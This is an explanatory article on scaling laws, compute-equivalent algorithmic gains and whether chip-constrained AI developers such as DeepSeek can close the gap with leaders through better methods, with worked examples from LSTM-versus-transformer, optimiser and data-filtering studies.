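# Scale-dependent algorithmic gains and catch-up by compute-constrained AI developers

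## Compute, scaling laws and compute-equivalent gains

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by finding methods that make better use of the computing power they have. Computing power comes from expensive specialised chips, and the United States restricts the sale of the most advanced ones to China. Whether better algorithms can make up for a shortage of these chips therefore matters to small companies, Chinese companies, and governments that hope to steer AI development by controlling hardware.

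Developers short of chips can make up much of the difference with better methods if those methods work equally well with little computing power, but they gain the least if the best methods help only in very large training runs. There is evidence for both possibilities. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the leading American models on standard tests, and reported a training cost of only $5.576 million (DeepSeek, 2024). But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the largest efficiency gains of the past decade appeared only in training runs that used a great deal of computing power.

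### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a useful assistant. It often starts with fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

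Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts a task and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. It is simplest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Developers call this version reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and use it to make "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

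Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan described it as one way Chinese developers improve their models when they are short of compute.

An ordinary ("dense") model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing mechanism sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, often just one or two, and leaves the others idle (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*). The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Its developers pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it, applied reinforcement learning, and distilled into it some of the reasoning ability of another DeepSeek model, R1.

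### Counting compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer carries out to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A simple rule gives a good estimate for pretraining:

C = 6ND

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes roughly four more. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameters instead would overstate its compute by a factor of about 18.

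FLOP measures an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert a model's FLOP into a dollar cost by dividing it by the speed a chip actually achieves, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying by an hourly rental price. They use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assume that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of that peak. At 25% and $2 an hour, the example above comes to about 13,500 chip-hours and $27,000.

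DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure in much the same way, by multiplying 2.788 million H800 hours by an assumed price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek says the figure excludes all earlier research and the ablation experiments, which are trial runs with one component removed or changed to see how much it matters.

That omission is normal, but it makes comparisons unreliable because a developer uses compute for several different things. The final training run produces the released model. Before that run, the developer also uses compute to run experiments at various sizes, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that it never releases. Afterwards, it uses compute for serving, also called inference, which means running the finished model for users and takes about 2N operations per token. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly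 half of its 2025 compute for serving and half for research and training. For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is almost exactly a thousand times the DeepSeek-V3 figure, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is a thousand times more efficient, because Anthropic's figure covers the whole company's compute for three months, including customers' queries, while DeepSeek's covers one training run.

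A compute-constrained developer is a laboratory or country that has several times less compute than the leaders, either because it lacks the money or because it cannot buy the chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the term "compute-poor" for developers with about ten times less compute, and includes many Chinese companies and many developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of the Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Having less compute limits how many experiments a developer can run, how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve.

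"Compute-constrained" is a relative label, and even the leading developers differ in how much compute they use. By Epoch AI's median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million.

### Scaling laws

Researchers judge pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. To compute it, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over many tokens. Lower is better. Loss falls with compute along a remarkably regular curve, and Gundlach and colleagues fit it with a common form of scaling law:

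L = E + A·C^(-a)

In the scaling law L = E + A·C^(-a), L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Even a reader who knew everything about English could not be sure of the next word after "she ordered a". The remaining term, A·C^(-a), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, so a method with a smaller A and the same exponent does better at every amount of compute. The scaling exponent, a, sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

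Scaling exponents are small, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. If a is 0.10, ten times as much compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much. If a is 0.08, halving it takes about 5,800 times as much, so a difference of only 0.02 in the exponent raises the compute required almost sixfold.

The formula assumes a good balance between model size and training tokens, since a developer can use the same 6ND to train a big model on few tokens or a small model on many. It also describes only how well a model predicts text. Lower loss generally goes with better performance on real tasks, but it doesn't measure that performance, which post-training can change a great deal.

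### The compute-equivalent gain

A 0.05 reduction in loss from one method cannot be compared directly with a three-point gain on a mathematics exam from another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, one measures performance at compute C with and without the improvement, then estimates C′, the compute that the old method would need to match the better result. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

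This procedure gives one number for one amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues extend it to a function, f(C), defined so that a model trained by the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as a model trained by the old method with compute C. If f(10²²) = 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to match a 10²² FLOP run of the old method.

In f(C), C is the old method's compute, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the improved model's compute. If a new-style run of 10²² FLOP matches an old-style run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is 100 under both conventions, but it is written as f(10²⁴) in the first and as the gain at 10²² in the second. This difference matters if the gain grows with compute, but not if it is constant.

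The scaling law shows where such growth can come from. Let the old method have the constants A₀ and a₀ and the new method A₁ and a₁, with the same irreducible loss E, since E belongs to the text and is the same for both methods. Setting the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C/f(C), and solving, gives

f(C) = (A₀/A₁)^(1/a₁) · C^(1 − a₀/a₁)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is a constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit as compute rises. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, f(C) grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain about four times larger. An Epoch AI essay on software progress describes the same contrast using a graph of capability against compute, where a constant gain moves the line sideways and a scale-dependent gain tilts it.

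A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the test used to measure it and the old method used as the baseline. A model that has learned to use a calculator may show a huge gain in arithmetic and none in history, while more training compute tends to help on most tasks. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is therefore rarely as useful as five times the training compute. A weak baseline makes the gain look larger, and if the baseline stops improving before it matches the new method, no amount of compute lets it catch up and f(C) has no finite value. With distillation, as Epoch AI points out, the usual count covers the compute of the smaller model but leaves out the compute used for the larger model that supplied the data.

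### Four shapes of gain

A gain is scale-invariant if it is the same factor at every amount of compute. For example, a method might give a twofold gain at both 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP. This example comes from *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A rising gain is larger for bigger runs. Searching for a name in a pile of cards shows the same pattern. In an unsorted pile of 1,000, a person checks about 500 cards on average. If the pile is in alphabetical order, they can check the middle card and discard the wrong half each time, which finds the name in about ten checks. With a million cards, the numbers are 500,000 and twenty. The faster method therefore reduces the number of checks by a factor of 50 for the small pile and 25,000 for the large one. Unless otherwise specified,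 "scale-dependent gain" means a rising gain.

Some methods help only in training runs above a certain size, called the crossover point. In the formula, f(C) is below 1 for small runs, where the method does harm, and above 1 for large ones. Sanderson and colleagues include this pattern in their definition of a "compute-dependent" advance. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning may behave somewhat like this, because a model too weak ever to succeed at a task gives the training nothing to reinforce. Developers with small budgets may therefore try a good idea at the only size they can afford, see it fail and drop it.

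The gain can also shrink as training runs get larger. Forethought mentions filtering training data as a possible example. Removing poor text helps a small run, which couldn't have used all the text anyway, but a very large run may lose more from having less text than it gains from the higher quality.

The table shows invented values of f(C) for one method of each kind.

| Shape | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
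|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rising | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Useful above a crossover | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Shrinking | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The gains from the rising method and the crossover method both grow as C^0.2 and differ only in where they start; the crossover is at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP, three of the four methods show the same gain of 2, so a researcher who tested only at that size could not distinguish those three. Measuring how a gain changes with compute requires training models with both the old and the new method at several amounts of compute, preferably far apart, and the largest of those runs are the hardest for a compute-constrained developer to carry out.

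## Experiments on which gains grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of test on the largest change yet in language model design, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Most of the best language models were LSTMs until about 2017. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, uses a mechanism called attention to access every earlier token directly.

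### LSTMs against transformers

The team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on C4, a public collection of web text. The "Modern" version of the transformer uses the components that developers now favour. The "Retro" version uses older choices for four of them: the nonlinear function inside each layer, the normalisation that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range, the encoding of each token's position, and the schedule for shrinking parameter adjustments during training.

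For each design, the researchers took the lowest loss at each amount of compute above 10¹⁶ FLOP, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted the scaling law L = E + A·C^(-a).

| Design | Scaling exponent a | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The transformers have larger coefficients, but their larger exponents more than offset them. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the fits give a reducible loss of about 3.4 for the LSTM and 2.8 for the Modern transformer, and the curves keep separating as compute increases. With these exponents, the gain from LSTM to Modern transformer grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

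The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with only about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 at a lower target loss. Extrapolating the curves to the compute used for leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

The other changes did much less. Gundlach and colleagues swapped single components in and out of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function, gave a gain of 1.17, and rotary encoding, a newer position encoding, gave 1.44. Normalising before each layer's main computation instead of after it gave 1.87. The learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

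Multiplying the separate estimates for the four components in the Retro model predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but changing all four at once gave only 1.33. Replacing just one of several components that were chosen to work together may hurt performance, which would make each look more important than it is. The measured gain of 1.33 is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.

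Gundlach and colleagues treat these component changes as scale-invariant because the Retro and Modern exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are so close. That is reasonable over the range they tested. If those exponents are exact, though, the gain would double over seven further orders of magnitude of compute, so the changes are scale-invariant only in the sense that any growth in the gain is too slow to matter much beside the LSTM result.

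The researchers also compared two optimisers, the procedures that set how far to adjust each parameter after each batch of text. Adam was 1.67 times as efficient as the older stochastic gradient descent, and the scaling exponents were again almost the same.

Another gain came from changing the balance between model size and training data, without a new architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 a Google DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction made little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had studied but gave a 3.7-fold gain at the compute of leading models in 2023.

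Putting everything together, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM at 2023 compute:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's advice
- 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6 from all the scale-invariant changes, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which the team took from other papers

Because these factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, so a gain of 100 counts twice as much as a gain of 10. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930 and a gain of 91 at 2017 compute, and many texts still quote those numbers.

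### How much the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer run in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 16 million times as much. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the estimated gain.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the total gain depends on the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by making that difference 25% larger or smaller. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value and changed only the slope, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the coefficient A alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is the better guide because changing the exponent alone moves the curve away from losses the team had measured. In both cases, most of the gain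 came from the transformer and Chinchilla. Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 had much less effect.

These ranges are not confidence intervals. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, far smaller than the changes in the test. A more serious concern is that the comparison may be unfair to the LSTM. All its results come from one basic recipe published in 2017, and researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs.

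The original recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and removing it lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The training signal in the LSTMs also reached back through only 32 tokens, while the transformers used sequences of 128. A better recipe might narrow the gap or even change the slope. The team did try two-layer LSTMs, but these did worse than the one-layer versions at every size. It also cites a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which likewise found a steeper exponent for transformers.

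The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute over the range tested. They are much weaker evidence on whether that advantage was a factor of 500 or 30,000 by 2023. They also leave out a lot, including better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, adds to this list the methods that made long inputs practical. Its rough guess is that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of ten.

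### Progress depends on the baseline

If the gain from a method grows with compute, its users can appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose a transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 levels of compute and 10N times as efficient at 2025 levels. If developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only train larger ones until 2025, their algorithms will appear to improve another tenfold, or about 39% a year, when measured against LSTMs.

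Gundlach and colleagues calculate the same effect for a series of Modern transformers, all with a mixture-of-experts design, trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary dense transformers. The second result assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is itself constant, which other researchers dispute.

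The 63% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how quickly a developer with fixed compute will improve. Forethought makes a similar comparison with numbers from the first version of the paper. By 2025, algorithms had improved on LSTMs by a factor of 21,400 when measured at the growing compute of leading models, but by a factor of only 155 when measured at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so a developer who already had transformers would have gained far less.

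### Optimisers in larger models

The evidence on optimisers extends to models with more than a billion parameters. Most of it concerns Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW (the standard version of Adam). AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted scaling laws for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, and got an exponent of about 0.05 for all three. Muon reached a given loss with 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and the modified version with 2.01 times less. Because the exponents were similar, these gains stayed roughly constant with scale. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach a given loss, with slightly greater savings in larger models.

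By contrast, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that Muon's gain over a well-tuned AdamW was at most 1.4x and fell to 1.1x in models with 1.2 billion parameters. The paper's scaling law predicts that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

That prediction is weak. With the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the fitted formulas predict losses at 7 billion parameters that differ by only about 0.002, less than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). The formulas also have different irreducible losses for the two optimisers, although these should be equal.

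*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, and their best values change with the size of the model. Researchers can tune them carefully in small models but rarely in large ones. When the team adjusted them for model size by a rule suited to each optimiser, Muon and two similar methods kept an about 1.4-fold gain over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rule, the gain quickly disappeared as the models grew.

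A constant gain can therefore look like a shrinking one if the researchers tune the large models badly. Small exponents make this worse, since with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute. An ordinary tuning mistake can therefore hide the whole advantage of a better optimiser. Bad tuning of the larger LSTMs would likewise make the transformer's gain appear to grow, but the mistake would have to be much bigger to produce a 29-fold gain than to hide a 1.4-fold one.

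### Methods that hurt small models

Sanderson and colleagues divided methods into "compute-dependent" ones, whose main benefit appears in large training runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at every size. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which they class as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of only about 1.7 each for rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, which they class as compute-independent.

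Each of these estimates measures a gain in a single comparison, so it doesn't show whether the gain grows with scale. The transformer figure, for example, comes from a 2017 translation test in which a small transformer matched or beat a competing system that used over 20 times as much compute.

The team therefore ran its own tests with nanoGPT, a small open-source version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They trained a compact model with about 50 million parameters and a full-size one with about 110 million, each for 50,000 steps, then counted how many steps each modified model needed to match the final loss of the unmodified one. If a modified model never reached that loss, they used its own best loss as the target.

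They chose two compute-dependent methods, sparse attention and multi-query attention. Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention makes the parallel parts of the attention mechanism share some of their stored data, so the finished model needs less memory.

| Change | Gain, compact model | Gain, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
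| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory. It cut the full model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but a FLOP count doesn't capture this saving because the number of steps barely changes.

Sanderson and colleagues emphasise the combined gain of about 3.5 from compute-independent methods, because a developer could get it without a large training run. But that gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which suggests that the gains from these "compute-independent" methods shrink with scale. The two model sizes are too close together to show whether the decline would continue, and the team stopped training long before the roughly 600,000 steps of a full nanoGPT run.

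The results for the compute-dependent methods are harder to use. The gains from both methods rose from well below 1 to just under it, as expected below a crossover point, but neither model was large enough to show a benefit. These gains also conflict with the reported losses. In the full model, both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

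Critics of an earlier version of the paper objected that it had tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention, and had judged it by the wrong measure, training loss. Multi-query attention is meant to make the finished model cheaper to run. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, the method made text generation about 12 times as fast but left training speed nearly unchanged. Training loss does not measure that benefit at any model size. Sanderson and colleagues' revised version adds a second compute-dependent method, sparse attention, but still does not test the transformer or mixture-of-experts models, the two methods behind its largest estimates. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM experiments therefore give stronger support than these experiments to the claim that the most valuable advances are compute-dependent.

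### Better data

Neither group tested better training data. In September 2026 researchers compared better data with better model design in a set of small training runs. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and used the recipes to train models on different collections. Loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, so they compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

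At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. Making both changes gave about 15, far less than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern for the parts of a transformer.

The balance between data and model design, about three to one in favour of data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, could be quite different at 10²⁵ FLOP. A small model has little capacity, so its developer must choose its training text carefully, while a large model has room for mediocre text as well. Strict filtering also forces the developer of a large model to repeat the remaining text many times. Some changes to model design mainly keep very large runs stable, so small experiments show little benefit from them. Short multiple-choice questions in English may also favour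 collections that select for educational English text.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the filtering part of this argument. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept half the text, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes for different numbers of steps, often repeating the same text many times.

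The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. This reversal required both a large enough model and enough training. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, while a model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with its results on most of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens.

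Larger models could even learn from deliberately damaged text. When the researchers added web pages with the words in random order, the smallest model got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually improved in most of the tests. A shuffled page still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep what it learns from such pages separate from what it learns from normal text, while a small one has to use the same limited capacity for both.

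The gain from filtering clearly fades with scale, but the point at which filtering stops helping depends on how much text the developer has. A model with a billion parameters had to go through the 670-million-token sample about once before unfiltered text gave better results. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, it took about ten passes. Using runs like these, Mohri and colleagues estimate that a developer with the whole 240-trillion-token collection would need about 10³⁰ FLOP before unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps 13% of the text. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,000 times less.

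The estimate extrapolates a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large, and it covers only dense models without post-training. Even if it is right, filtering will still help every developer for some time, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to remain important wherever compute is scarce. But its advantage should shrink well before 10³⁰ FLOP, because developers can use milder filters as their compute grows. Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 for models trained on images and text.

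## What scale-dependent gains do to a compute gap

If the best methods work better in large training runs, a developer with little compute seems to lose twice. It has less compute to begin with, and it gets less out of each new method. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their LSTM experiments that larger developers gain more from algorithmic progress than smaller ones. Written out in full, the argument that better algorithms cannot replace missing hardware has four premises:

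1. With equally good methods, the developer with more compute trains the better model.
2. The most valuable new methods give larger gains in larger training runs.
3. Leading developers can use any method that compute-constrained developers can use.
4. What matters is how a model compares with the best models of the same date, and better performance stays valuable however good models become.

Therefore, compute-constrained developers cannot fully make up for missing hardware with better algorithms.

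Premise 1 is what scaling laws describe, though a developer can waste compute through bad engineering. Premises 1 and 3 together are almost enough to establish the conclusion. A larger developer that knows all of a smaller one's methods could repeat the smaller one's best training run and still have most of its compute left over, so it can always do at least as well. This doesn't require premise 2. Scale dependence matters only for the stronger claim that better methods widen the gap, and whether they do depends on how one measures the gap.

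### Two developers switch to transformers

Suppose a smaller developer has 10²¹ FLOP for a training run and a larger one has 10²² FLOP. Both train LSTMs, then switch to transformers. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small training runs give a reducible loss of 39.7·C^(-0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2·C^(-0.093) for the Modern transformer.

| | Smaller developer (10²¹ FLOP) | Larger developer (10²² FLOP) |
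|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss with an LSTM | 1.56 | 1.33 |
| Reducible loss with a transformer | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| FLOP an LSTM would need to match that transformer | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gain from switching | about 1,300 | about 3,200 |

The third row comes from setting the LSTM formula equal to the transformer's loss and solving for C. For the smaller developer, that gives (39.7/0.96)^(1/0.067), or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

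The tenfold gap has become a 24-fold gap when measured in LSTM compute. In general, a gap of G becomes G^(a₁/a₀), where a₀ and a₁ are the old and new scaling exponents. The gap in transformer compute is still exactly tenfold, and this is the measure that matters to someone buying chips, because nobody who has transformers would try to catch up by training an LSTM. The smaller developer therefore still needs ten times its present compute.

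Measured by reducible loss, the smaller developer has fallen further behind in relative terms. Its loss was 17% higher than the larger developer's with LSTMs and is 24% higher with transformers. In absolute terms it has caught up slightly, because the difference between the two losses fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

All of these numbers are extrapolations far beyond the experiments. The larger developer's run is about 50,000 times the size of the largest transformer run Gundlach and colleagues trained. The 24-fold figure is more robust because it depends only on the ratio of the exponents. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the 24 would become 18 or 34, and the smaller developer's gain of 1,300 would become about 250 or 9,900. These alternatives change the LSTM's exponent and keep its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

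The table holds the transformer's compute fixed. Gundlach and colleagues' f(C), which holds the LSTM's compute fixed, gives gains of only 178 at 10²¹ FLOP and 339 at 10²² for the same two curves.

### Other kinds of gain

The next table shows how different improvements affect the same two LSTM developers. The constant, crossover and shrinking gains are invented, and each is the gain a developer gets at its own compute.

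| Improvement | Gap in LSTM compute | Smaller developer's excess reducible loss | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 17% | 0.22 |
| Both switch to transformers | 24× | 24% | 0.19 |
| Both get a constant gain of 5 | 10× | 17% | 0.20 |
| Only the smaller developer gets a constant gain of 5 | 2× | 5% | 0.06 |
| Crossover: 0.5 at 10²¹ FLOP, 2 at 10²² | 20× | 22% | 0.28 |
| Shrinking: 4 at 10²¹ FLOP, 1 at 10²² | 2.5× | 6% | 0.08 |

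A constant gain that both developers share does not change the compute gap between them. Epoch AI makes the same point about compute-poor companies, arguing that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

If only the smaller developer has the improvement, the gap shrinks by the full gain, whether or not the gain depends on scale. A gain of 10 would close it. If the smaller developer alone had switched to transformers, its model would have matched an LSTM trained with 130 times the larger developer's compute.

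With a crossover, the smaller developer keeps its old method because the new one would halve the value of its compute. This is the only row in which the gap widens by every measure. The shrinking gain narrows the gap even though both developers have it. Data filtering may be a real example. A shared method of this kind can at most bring the smaller developer level with the larger one, because the larger one could always copy the smaller one's training run.

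So the argument holds for a developer that wants to match the frontier, has no important method that others lack, and works on problems where small improvements remain valuable. It fails if the developer has an exclusive gain as large as the compute gap, if new methods favour small training runs strongly enough, or if the developer only wants to reach a fixed capability and doesn't mind reaching it later.

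### Can a smaller developer keep a method to itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme form of scale dependence. In its model, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose the smaller developer has T = 1 and the larger has T = 10. If A rises from 1 to 10, the larger developer's capability rises from 10 to 100, while the smaller one's stays at 1. Further algorithmic progress doesn't help the smaller developer until it gets more compute.

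The same researchers suggest why the past may be a poor guide to such a developer's future. Companies were scaling up their compute, so they looked for methods that worked at scale. A developer with no prospect of more compute would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The researchers' suggestion is a conjecture, and nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found. But this is the most promising route for a smaller developer, because a method that mainly helps small runs doesn't have to stay secret.

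Secrecy does matter for methods that help at every scale, and it probably favours the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Large developers can also hire more of the best researchers. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

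Smaller developers do have one advantage in research. A failed training run costs them less, so they can risk trying untested methods while the leaders stick to methods they trust. DeepSeek found several efficient methods under these conditions, but it published them, so richer competitors can use them too.

### Matching the frontier and reaching a fixed capability

Many developers need a model that can do a particular job, such as writing working code or translating contracts, rather than the best model available. They don't care when frontier models first became able to do that job. Pilz and colleagues provide the standard way to separate this goal from matching the frontier.

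They treat a model's performance as a function of the money that its developer spends on training compute. Cheaper hardware buys more FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each FLOP. Either improvement has two effects:

- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, and this is true of the largest budgets too.

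The access effect can be large. Training a model to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues describe a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with some "Capability X", followed by the medium-sized company and then the individual. By the time the individual can do it, both companies have much better models.

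Both effects appear in the LSTM example. The larger developer's LSTM had a reducible loss of 1.33, and a transformer reaches that loss with about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 3% of the smaller developer's compute budget. The smaller developer therefore passes the old frontier but has only a tenth of the compute it needs to match the new one. Even a strongly scale-dependent gain can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach old capabilities.

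Pilz and colleagues took the two effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which discusses data instead of compute. Tucker and colleagues noted that better data efficiency doesn't change the competitors' order if they all have the same algorithms and their datasets don't change. They also modelled an improvement that Pilz and colleagues left out, which works as if every competitor received the same amount of extra data. Training a model on one task before adapting it to another can have this effect.

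A fixed compute bonus helps the smaller developer most. Giving each developer in the example an extra 10²¹ FLOP would cut the gap from 10× to 5.5×. A powerful model that anyone can download and build on is roughly this kind of bonus.

Pilz and colleagues first assume, for simplicity, that every developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and that nobody can use anyone else's models. They then relax all three assumptions. The largest developers have raised their spending fastest and kept some of their methods secret, which adds to their lead. But smaller developers can download released models or pay to use closed ones.

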